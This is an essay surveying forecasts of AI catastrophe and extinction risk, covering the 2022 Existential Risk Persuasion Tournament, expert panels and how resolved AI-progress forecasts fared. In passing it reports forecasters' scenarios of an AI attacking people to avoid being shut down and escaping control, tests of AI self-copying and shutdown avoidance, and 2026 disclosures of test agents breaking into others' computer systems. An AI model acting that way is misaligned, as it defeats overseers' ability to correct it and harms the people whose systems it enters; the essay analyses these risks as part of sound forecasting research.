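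They also argue that the calculations are most useful for finding weak points. The Reactor Safety Study drew attention to small leaks and operator errors, which were central to the Three Mile Island accident four years later. This is a good reason to do the calculations, but it doesn't show that the totals are reliable. Pessimistic assumptions could make a particular total too high. But analysts can include only the shared causes they know about, so adding more of them reduces the problem without removing it.

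### Which conditions apply to AI

These cases differ in who made the estimate, how they made it, whether they were responsible for the system, and whether the danger was in the news.

| Estimate | Made by | Method | Danger in the news | Responsible for the system | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling GDP | Economists | Judgment and models | Often | No | Probably slightly too high |
| Stock market crash | Investors | Judgment | Often | No | Far too high |
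| Shuttle loss | Managers | Unclear | Little before Challenger | Yes | Far too low |
| Shuttle loss | Engineers | Mostly judgment | Possibly, if they answered after Challenger | Yes | About right |
| Core melt | Analysts for the regulator | Calculation | Sometimes | Indirectly | Probably too low |

There are too few cases to separate the effects of these conditions. The estimates that were far too high came from outsiders who relied on their feelings about a much-discussed danger. The estimates that were too low came from people who worked on the system or for its regulator, but the Shuttle engineers also worked on the system they were assessing, and their estimates were good.

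Most superforecasters who estimate the risk from AI don't build AI systems or depend on them commercially, so they have less reason than the Shuttle managers to want a reassuring answer. In this respect they resemble the economists, who also forecast a system they don't control. People who work at AI companies are more like the Shuttle managers and engineers. A low estimate from an executive with a product to release deserves the suspicion Feynman had of NASA management, but a researcher at the same company may be more like the engineers.

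Estimates of AI catastrophe are mostly judgments, because there is no record of component failures from which to calculate them. They are therefore more like the investors' answers than the reactor study. But some forecasters add up the probabilities of the different ways AI could cause extinction, or multiply the probabilities of the steps they think a catastrophe would require. Like reactor analysts, they can leave out paths and shared causes, and they have less experience to help them notice what is missing.

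News coverage of AI could push estimates up, as negative market coverage seems to have done for crash estimates. This is less of a concern for the 0.38% median from the 2022 tournament, because forecasters gave those estimates before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought AI far more attention. Forecasters who gave such low estimates also don't appear to have been very frightened. News coverage is a better reason to doubt high estimates from later surveys of the public.

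The 0.38% estimate is more like the overpredictions in who made it and how, but its size is closer to that of the underpredictions. The investors and economists who overpredicted gave probabilities of 10% to 20%, while the estimates that turned out too low were all far below 1%. An estimate of 1 in 100,000 can be too low by a factor of 1,000, but it can be too high by at most a thousandth of a percentage point. There is also a selection effect, because accidents draw attention to tiny estimates that were wrong, while few people examine the tiny estimates for machines that never failed.

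A 0.38% risk of extinction spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100 is about 1 in 20,000 a year, the same as the Reactor Safety Study's figure for a core melt per reactor. Because hundreds of reactors ran at once, engineers had thousands of reactor-years of experience from which to learn that their figure might be too low. Forecasters of extinction can observe only one humanity, so they gain just one year of evidence each year.

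## Where the sub-1% estimates of AI extinction come from

The 0.38% median comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that Tetlock co-founded, ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology and other possible sources of catastrophe. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but she must have swapped the numbers, because her own table lists 88 superforecasters who answered the AI questions.

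### How the tournament worked

Participants began by forecasting alone. Superforecasters next discussed the questions with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. The organisers then merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and the combined teams debated and forecast again. Finally, each team read another team's arguments before its members gave their last answers. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, which had 59 questions, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

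The organisers wanted to reward accuracy, but they could not award a prize for correctly forecasting human extinction after it happened, so they gave prizes for good written arguments instead. For dates after 2030, they also used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predict the answers of other superforecasters and experts, and those who come closest score highest. The organisers hoped that people who can predict other careful forecasters' conclusions also understand the subject.

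A good reciprocal score doesn't mean the forecast is good, though, because the participant's own probability didn't count toward the score. Someone who privately put the risk at 10% could guess that the superforecasters' median would be below 1% and earn a high score, whether the true risk was 10% or 0.1%.

Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of AI risk. The best fifth of the superforecasters on this measure had a median of 0.088% for extinction by 2100. The best fifth of the AI experts, only five people, had a median of 0.24%. Hadshar notes that superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while both groups predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have spent years discussing forecasts with each other, so their scores may reflect familiarity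 with each other's thinking more than insight into AI.

### What the two groups estimated

The tournament defined a catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. It defined extinction as AI killing everyone or reducing the population below 5,000. Neither definition covers an outcome in which AI permanently takes power from humans but leaves them alive.

| Median probability | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
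|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' answers varied widely around their median. The middle half of their estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, so about a quarter of them gave a lower figure than the median superforecaster. Across both groups, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of estimates ranged from less than one in a million to 37%.

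The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is also not precise to two decimal places. After the tournament, 78 of the 88 superforecasters answered another survey, and the median tournament forecast among those 78 was 0.225%. Removing ten people can move the median by at most five places in the ranking, so only a few forecasts lie between 0.225% and 0.38%.

The groups differed mostly on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. The experts' median for catastrophe by 2100 was 5.6 times the superforecasters'. The groups differed much less on how likely a catastrophe would be to end in extinction. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts. These ratios are rough, because a ratio of medians needn't match what any one person believes.

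The groups' estimates were also closer at longer horizons. The experts' extinction estimate was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, but 8 times for 2100. The superforecasters placed more than nine-tenths of their 0.38% risk after 2050.

The superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for AI was much higher than their estimates for extinction by 2100 from nuclear weapons (0.074%) or from natural causes such as asteroids (0.0043%). When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce the various risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

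### How much depends on when advanced AI arrives

The superforecasters mostly expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, to arrive this century. Their median probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists was about 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. Dividing their 0.38% estimate of AI extinction by 75% gives a risk of about 0.5% if AGI arrives. So their estimate was low mainly because they expected humanity to survive AGI.

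The survey after the tournament tested this more directly by asking participants to assume that advanced AI had arrived by 2070. One version of the question defined AGI as AI that could cheaply and fully replace human labour, or that changed the world as profoundly as such AI would. Another asked about "transformative AI", defined as AI arriving in a world where annual output rises more than 15% above its previous peak. The table shows the median probability of extinction by 2100.

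| Assumption | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.225% | 2% |
| AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |

The experts' unconditional estimate is about nine times the superforecasters'. The ratio falls to six if AGI is assumed, and to three if transformative AI is assumed. Disagreement about timing therefore explains some of the gap, but much of it remains.

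The estimates also depend on the cut-off date. When it was moved from 2100 to 2200, the superforecasters' estimate given AGI by 2070 rose from 1% to 3%, while the experts' rose only from 6% to 7%. Many superforecasters seem to have thought that if AI did destroy humanity, it would take longer than the experts expected.

### The reasons each side gave

Forecasters with low estimates relied heavily on the argument that killing nearly everyone would be hard. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted tribes have about ten thousand members, twice the threshold for extinction. On this view, an AI would have little reason to hunt them down, and the world's armies would resist long before it reached them. These forecasters also doubted that people would give AI control over anything dangerous enough to cause extinction, and they expected governments to regulate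 it if the danger grew. Some added that earlier predictions of imminent AGI had failed.

Forecasters with higher estimates thought that an AI might improve itself until it could find methods nobody had considered. They thought it might kill people without aiming to. One team imagined a system that lowered the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metals from corroding. This is a reasonable answer to the point about remote tribes, because the change would reach them too. These forecasters also thought a system might attack people to prevent them from shutting it down. They expected companies and armies to hand control to AI for efficiency, and they worried that one careless developer would be enough to cause extinction.

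The argument about remote populations is strongest against extinction by deliberate attack. It does little to rule out a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity, since most people live in places that are easy to reach. Because the two groups gave similar chances that a catastrophe would end in extinction, the argument can't explain much of the gap between them. Their disagreement about whether AI would become powerful and escape control probably explains more of it.

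### Why few people changed their minds

The organisers hoped that discussion would bring the groups together. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, despite rewards for sharing their best arguments. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the institute asked a few participants again in May 2023, two months after GPT-4's release, and they mostly kept their views.

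Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought the discussion was spread too thinly over the 59 questions and had stopped being productive after a couple of weeks. In comments quoted below Hadshar's post, he says many superforecasters saw recent AI progress as the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. He couldn't get them to look closely enough to understand why he disagreed. He guessed that about half of their disagreement over AI's impact came from different views of how powerful it would become this century.

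Other participants complained about careless answers. One remembered people giving an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. A few absurd answers have little effect on a median. Widespread carelessness would be a more serious problem, but a handful of recollections can't show how common it was.

The choice of experts probably affected the gap. A commenter on the post cites the tournament report's finding that 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement work on AI risk, so the experts may have been more worried than AI researchers in general. But familiarity with the arguments could make people more concerned. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were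 the least concerned about catastrophe. This could be because the arguments are convincing or because worried people are more likely to read them.

### The 2023 follow-up

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics of AI risk, mainly superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were concerned about it. It asked them for the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, which includes extinction and a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The concerned group said 20% and the sceptics said 0.12%, according to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so we can infer little about forecasters in general from the size of the gap.

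The two groups looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. But the researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 1 point of the 20-point gap. Each group could reconcile most of what might happen by 2030 with its existing view of the century.

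The sceptics and the concerned group nearly agreed over a much longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years. The sceptics mainly rejected the idea that AI would destroy humanity within a few decades, but they weren't confident that it would turn out well.

A former employee of the institute writes in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that much of the disagreement came from fundamental differences in worldview. Someone who expects institutions to adapt to each new technology and someone who expects a more capable agent to take control can make very different forecasts about the same AI system. If that is the source of the gap, more facts about current systems will close it only slowly.

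### Percentages and "1 in X" answers

The wording of a question can change estimates of very low probabilities far more than months of debate did. The institute asked 912 US college graduates to give the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. The median answer was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI.

In a follow-up with people from the same sample, the institute first gave ten examples of probabilities, several of them very low. The examples included a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn will become US president. Respondents then gave their estimates by filling in the X in "1 in X".

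| Median answer from the public | As a percentage | As "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

For AI, the estimate given as a percentage is 600,000 times the estimate given as "1 in X". Most of these people can't have had a firm probability in mind. They may have wanted to say that extinction was possible but unlikely, and picked a number that sounded unlikely in the format they were given.

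The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it doesn't show which change made the difference. A better test would randomly assign some people to answer in percentages after seeing examples of rare events, such as a 0.0003% chance of death by lightning, and others to answer "1 in X" after seeing examples of common ones, such as rolling a five with a die.

The comparison doesn't show that either format is accurate, because there is no outcome to check the answers against. The extinction rate of mammals gives some reason to doubt the lower answers, though it doesn't show that 5% is right. A typical mammal species lasts roughly a million years, which implies about a 1-in-13,000 chance of dying out in any 78-year period. Humans are more widespread than most mammals, but 1 in 15 million is more than a thousand times lower than that, and it is supposed to include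 the risk from nuclear war and AI.

Superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities, so the format probably affects them less. Their median for AI extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million, so answering in percentages didn't stop them from giving tiny numbers. It could still have raised their answers for 2100. The comparison covered only the public, whose answers differed between formats by a six-figure multiple. A smaller effect among experts and superforecasters could still be important. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists finding and validating better ways to ask for low probabilities as a goal for the institute's later research.

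The background material for the AI question may have influenced answers as well. It listed seven earlier estimates: four of 5%, one of 10%, one range from 0 to 10%, and one of 0.05%. A commenter on Hadshar's post suspects that the experts stayed close to these numbers. A participant who put the chance of extinction at 22% thought that others were reluctant to go above the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% for fear of seeming even more extreme. But the superforecasters saw the same list and ended well below most of it, so it can't easily explain their low figure.

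### Estimates since 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In a 2026 survey, described in its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute asked for the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population. The AI experts put this at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The XPT's AI experts had said 0.35% and 5%.

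The estimate for 2050 has fallen by more than half, even though AI has advanced greatly. Part of the reason may be that different people answered. If the new panel includes fewer people who already worked on AI risk, its median could be lower even if nobody became less worried.

It is unclear whether the gap between experts and superforecasters has changed. If superforecasters still gave 0.73% for 2050, the experts' figure would be less than three times theirs, down from seven times in 2022. But superforecasters may have changed their estimate too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median superforecaster now expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Superforecasters could still think AGI less dangerous than experts do, even though they no longer expect it later. The panel's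 question about catastrophe also doesn't directly update the 0.38% estimate for extinction.

The groups seem to disagree less about nearer-term dangers. In the discussion *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, the institute's chief executive wrote that superforecasters and experts had so far been relatively aligned on the risks of AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks. Their large disagreement about extinction may therefore depend more on what they expect from future systems than on a general difference in how much danger they see in AI.

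Other recent estimates are harder to compare. The forecasting site Metaculus had a mean of 5% for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 as of March 2026, with about 3 points of that from AI, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). The AI portion is about eight times the superforecasters' median, but it comes from a mean, so the gap between the typical Metaculus user and the typical superforecaster may not be that large.

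The institute has also begun collecting forecasts from AI models. Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)* that the models' forecasts give a chance of less than 0.5% by 2030, and less than 5% by 2050, that AI kills about a billion people. These limits are consistent with the 2026 experts' estimates. But the models were probably trained on text that includes earlier human estimates, so their agreement with the experts is weak evidence that the experts are right.

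Some people inside AI companies give far higher estimates. Harford quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. That is at least five times the chance the expert panel gave to a much smaller catastrophe over a longer period.

IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that 272 experts in an MIT study judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. Catastrophic harm included losses of more than $100 billion, so a severe cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. The article also says that the institute's earlier tournament put extinction from AI this century near 3%, but that was the experts' median, not the superforecasters'.

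## What resolved forecasts about AI show

Participants in the 2022 tournament made some forecasts for the next three years that can already be checked, unlike their forecasts of extinction by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) compares forecasts with outcomes for 38 questions about AI, climate technology, bioweapons and nuclear weapons. The institute counts 172 questions in all, probably because it counts each date in the tournament's 59 questions separately.

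### AI progress in the tournament

Three of the questions were about the best score any AI model would reach by June 2025 on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems. The benchmarks were MATH, which has competition mathematics problems; MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects; and QuALITY, which has questions about long passages of text. Another question was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

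| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The percentages for the three benchmarks presumably mean the chance forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the actual one, since the chance of any exact score is close to zero. For example, if a forecaster gives a 50% chance that the best score will be 60% or more and a 5% chance that it will be 85% or more, and the best model scores 85%, the percentage for that forecast is 5%.

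On this reading, an unbiased forecaster would average 50%, because half of the actual scores should land above the middle of the forecast range. The superforecasters' 9.7% is therefore a large error, but it would be larger if the four questions had been yes-or-no with obvious answers.

The Olympiad question should also be left out of the averages, because it asked for a year and so could resolve by mid-2025 only if AI won gold early. Had AI failed, the question would still be open and would not have counted in the forecasters' favour. Without it, the averages are 12% for superforecasters and 30% for experts. If the three remaining benchmarks were independent, a calibrated forecaster would average 12% or less about 1% of the time, and 30% or less about 12% of the time. But the same language models were tested on all three, and if their scores were perfectly correlated, those chances would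 rise to 12% and 30%. So the superforecasters probably did underestimate AI progress, while the experts' record on these benchmarks could be bad luck.

The experts thought an early gold medal at the Olympiad was almost four times as likely as the superforecasters did. This difference is much clearer in the logarithmic score than in the Brier score.

### Climate technology and the no-change forecast

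By contrast, forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen produced with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Plants that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high.

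The superforecasters expected too little progress in AI and too much in climate technology. The experts expected more progress in both, so they were less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. A general tendency to expect technology to advance quickly would produce both results, though different experts may have specialised in the two subjects. The experts' more accurate AI forecasts are therefore weak evidence that they understood AI better.

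One possible reason for the contrast is that a benchmark score can jump as soon as one company releases a better model. Even after a good laboratory result, companies still have to finance and build plants to produce cheap hydrogen or capture carbon on a large scale.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat a no-change forecast or a rule that extended the current trend. According to the institute, this was because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and others were about slow-moving quantities that kept to their trends.

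On a small set of such questions, the no-change rule can win even if its forecasts of zero were too low. It must have done badly on the AI benchmarks, where predicting no improvement was further off than the superforecasters' forecasts, so its overall success came from the other subjects.

Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change forecast, but no evidence that they beat extending the trend. The comparison with the trend matters for AI because extending the trend is the natural alternative to asking a crowd.

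### Accuracy and views on long-run risk

The Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their risk estimates for 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of each long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Because the most accurate participants were not clearly more or less worried about AI than the others, their record does little to settle the dispute over extinction.

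This result can't rule out a real connection, because 38 questions measure skill poorly and most of them had nothing to do with AI. Suppose the correlation between true skill and a person's estimate of AI risk is 0.3, but only a quarter of the variation in measured accuracy comes from skill and the rest from luck. The expected correlation between measured accuracy and the estimate is then 0.3 × √0.25, or 0.15. With 169 people, that is right at the threshold for statistical significance.

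In this tournament, forecasters with better short-run records didn't tend to give higher or lower estimates of extinction risk. This still weakens the common argument that low estimates deserve trust because of superforecasters' records. It also weakens the common counterargument that the benchmark results show the better forecasters were more worried.

### Other forecasts of AI progress

AI researchers once had a reputation for overpredicting progress. In 1965, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human job within twenty years. Prominent people still make bold predictions that fail. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, counts one success among five settled predictions. The failures include Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete. But the site selects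 the most prominent predictions, so its tally doesn't show how accurate the average forecaster is.

More systematic records from the early 2020s mostly show that forecasters underpredicted progress on benchmarks. Between 2021 and 2023, the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran contests to forecast scores on benchmarks such as MATH. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, the superforecasters more so. Machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters hadn't. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), however, says experts underestimated progress more than forecasters did, so it is unclear who did worse. It also describes a survey from mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, in which machine-learning researchers thought AI was years away from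 writing a high-school history essay.

These confirmations of the tournament result are only partly independent of it. Steinhardt's contests and the tournament both included the MATH benchmark, and forecasters who failed to foresee the rapid improvement of language models would have been wrong in both.

The forecasting site Metaculus has a more mixed record. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined where the actual values fell within the predicted ranges for 69 resolved questions, with horizons from six months to more than six years. If the forecasts were unbiased, the actual values should be spread evenly from the bottom of the range to the top. They were for the questions as a whole, but the results varied by subject. Metaculus forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research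 papers. Their forecasts of economic indicators were slightly too high, but the difference could be due to chance.

Metaculus underpredicted AI progress on questions about benchmarks and overpredicted it on questions about computing power. The benchmark questions seem more relevant to what AI can do. Prieto points out that one computing measure mostly covered supercomputers that weren't used to train AI, and that the number of new papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines. He also notes that most of the forecasts came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, a period that felt quite different from what followed.

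Yes-or-no questions on Metaculus are less informative. Prieto cites a 2021 analysis that found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected more progress than occurred. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* examines 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, on which the site's Brier score was 0.207. In a simulation, perfectly calibrated forecasts scored worse than that nearly a quarter of the time, so the record is compatible with good calibration.

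### Forecasts for 2025

Underprediction was much less common in a later survey. AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends, asked 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025 what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. The research organisation Epoch AI compared the median answers with the actual outcomes.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Score shown to forecasters | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
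| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The medians were close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench Verified, and too low on OSWorld and especially Cybench. These respondents weren't typical forecasters. Half expected that by 2030 AI could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. This group expected unusually fast progress and made roughly accurate forecasts, which suggests that the earlier forecasts were too low partly because of who made them. The one-year horizon probably helped too, since it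 leaves less room for surprises than three years.

The FrontierMath forecasts were less accurate than their overall median suggests. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24%. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) reports that this score already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. These early respondents badly underpredicted progress, and the overall median of 40% was close to the outcome because later respondents had seen o3's result.

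Some of the Cybench error came from out-of-date information. The survey gave 35% as the best score so far, but AI Digest later learned that a US government institute had already measured 45%. Epoch also suggests that respondents expected companies to avoid publishing scores that might make their models look dangerous. That would be an error about what companies would report, not about what the models could do.

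The same respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated public concern about technology. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion, but Epoch AI calculates that even the faster growth rates they had in mind would have given only about $19 billion from the correct figure of $6.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

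Revenue, a real-world measure, beat expectations by more than most of the benchmarks did. This complicates an idea Prieto considered in 2023, that AI beats expectations on tests but falls short of them in the real world.

### The institute's expert panel

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel can be used to check more recent expectations. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's first three surveys of 339 experts. Superforecasters largely agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress. Both groups expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did.

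In a survey that closed in December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes this as a sign that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

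The size of this surprise is uncertain, because the test had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. According to a note below the institute's post, earlier models had each solved only one, though not always the same one, and together they had solved three. A model able to solve 14% of such problems would solve at least five out of 15 about 5% of the time by luck. A lucky result is even more likely when many models take the test and only the best score counts. The forecast for 2026 was still too low, because the question depends on the best score and not on a model's underlying ability.

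Superforecasters don't always expect the slowest progress. In a survey published in February 2026, the panel forecast when AI would beat a superforecaster benchmark on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting accuracy. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the median forecasts as 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Many superforecasters said the test favoured AI because it included many questions about weather, sport and financial data.

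By July 2026, an analysis by the institute suggested that AI had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. If that is right, even the 2028 forecast may be too late. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, replies in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from July 2024 and come from people who worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts.

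A comparison with live competitors supports a more cautious version of the institute's claim. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. AI has clearly improved at forecasting faster than the public expected, but people still dispute whether it has overtaken good human teams.

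### From capability to harm

A benchmark score measures what a model can do on a test. For that ability to cause a catastrophe, someone must deploy the model where it can do damage, the model must act harmfully or help someone who does, and the safeguards must fail. A forecaster can be wrong about the score and right about these later steps, or the reverse.

Assessments of dangerous capabilities bear more directly on harm. AI Digest's survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its models' risk ratings during 2025. Respondents gave a 60% chance to a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity, and 65% to the same rise in autonomy, which covers a model's ability to improve itself or avoid a shutdown. They gave 30% to a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Epoch counts all three as having happened. If the ratings were independent, the respondents' figures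 imply about a 12% chance of all three rises, so the result is only mildly surprising.

The weapons rating is also open to dispute. OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and AI Digest said then that it could no longer resolve the question. Epoch AI later judged that GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the original standard, because it could give non-experts meaningful help. Forecasters who had doubted that AI would invent new kinds of weapon were apparently right, but the standard didn't require AI to invent any.

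In a 2025 study of AI and virology, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters. Most of the experts thought AI wouldn't cross one critical capability threshold until 2030, but it had done so by early 2025, so they underestimated the pace of progress. The participants also estimated that recent AI capabilities could make a human-caused epidemic two to five times as likely. Nobody has been able to check that estimate, because distinguishing a doubled risk from an unchanged one would take many years of epidemic data.

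### Forecasts of harm that can be scored

None of the resolved questions above were about deaths or damage caused by AI. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems. People who had warned about loss of control can fairly treat these cases as support for their view, but a warning can't be scored as a forecast unless it includes a probability and a date.

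One of the closest forecasts made beforehand was a 65% chance of a higher autonomy rating, but it concerned OpenAI's assessment of a model rather than an incident. The question about self-copying AI from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project with sceptical and concerned forecasters is more relevant. However, it runs until 2030, and breaking into a computer system would not be enough on its own for a yes answer.

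Several other forecasts of harm will resolve in the next few years, including the MIT experts' five-year forecasts reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These experts thought 18 risks were each at least 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be at least 85%, and five years without one would be strong evidence that the experts had overpredicted. But the risks overlap, and an expert who thinks one underlying cause drives most of them could give a much lower overall figure without contradiction.

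These answers will be hard to score for other reasons too. The experts assumed that current practices would continue, so if the harm doesn't occur, they could say that new laws or safeguards prevented it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* also counts as catastrophic harm not only large losses of life or money but the collapse of privacy or democratic norms. Reasonable people could disagree in 2031 about whether a country's democratic norms had collapsed.

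In its 2026 survey on AI catastrophe, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel about a smaller AI harm event and about financial losses from cybercrime. These two questions should be more useful for judging forecasters than the catastrophe questions, because smaller harms are more common and researchers can count the losses each year. But a rise in cybercrime losses would need careful interpretation, because criminals can steal more money without using AI.

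The 2022 tournament's forecasts of catastrophe by 2030 will probably reveal very little, because both medians in Hadshar's summary were very low. If someone starts out thinking the two medians are equally likely to be right, and no catastrophe happens by 2030, their confidence in the superforecasters' figure should rise only from 50% to 50.1%.

A better test is whether Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Someone who started with equal confidence in the two forecasts should become 90% confident in the experts' if he does, and 52% confident in the superforecasters' if he doesn't. But like the benchmarks, this question is about how capable AI becomes, and a forecaster could be badly wrong about that and still be right that AI won't kill a tenth of humanity.

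## Which way a sub-1% estimate could be wrong

Resolved forecasts can't show whether the superforecasters' 0.38% is too high or too low, so people who suspect either error have to argue from how forecasters arrive at such numbers. Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, accepts that its figures could be wrong in either direction. He says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

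### The argument that worried people inflate the estimates

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who write AI as Normal Technology, argued in 2024 that estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI are probably inflated. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and their colleagues then reinforce the belief. Among people who work on AI safety, they say, giving a high estimate has become a way to show commitment. They suspect a milder bias among forecasters, because worrying about extinction might make someone more likely to take up forecasting. There is little evidence that could change anyone's mind about AI extinction, so people tend to keep the views they started with.

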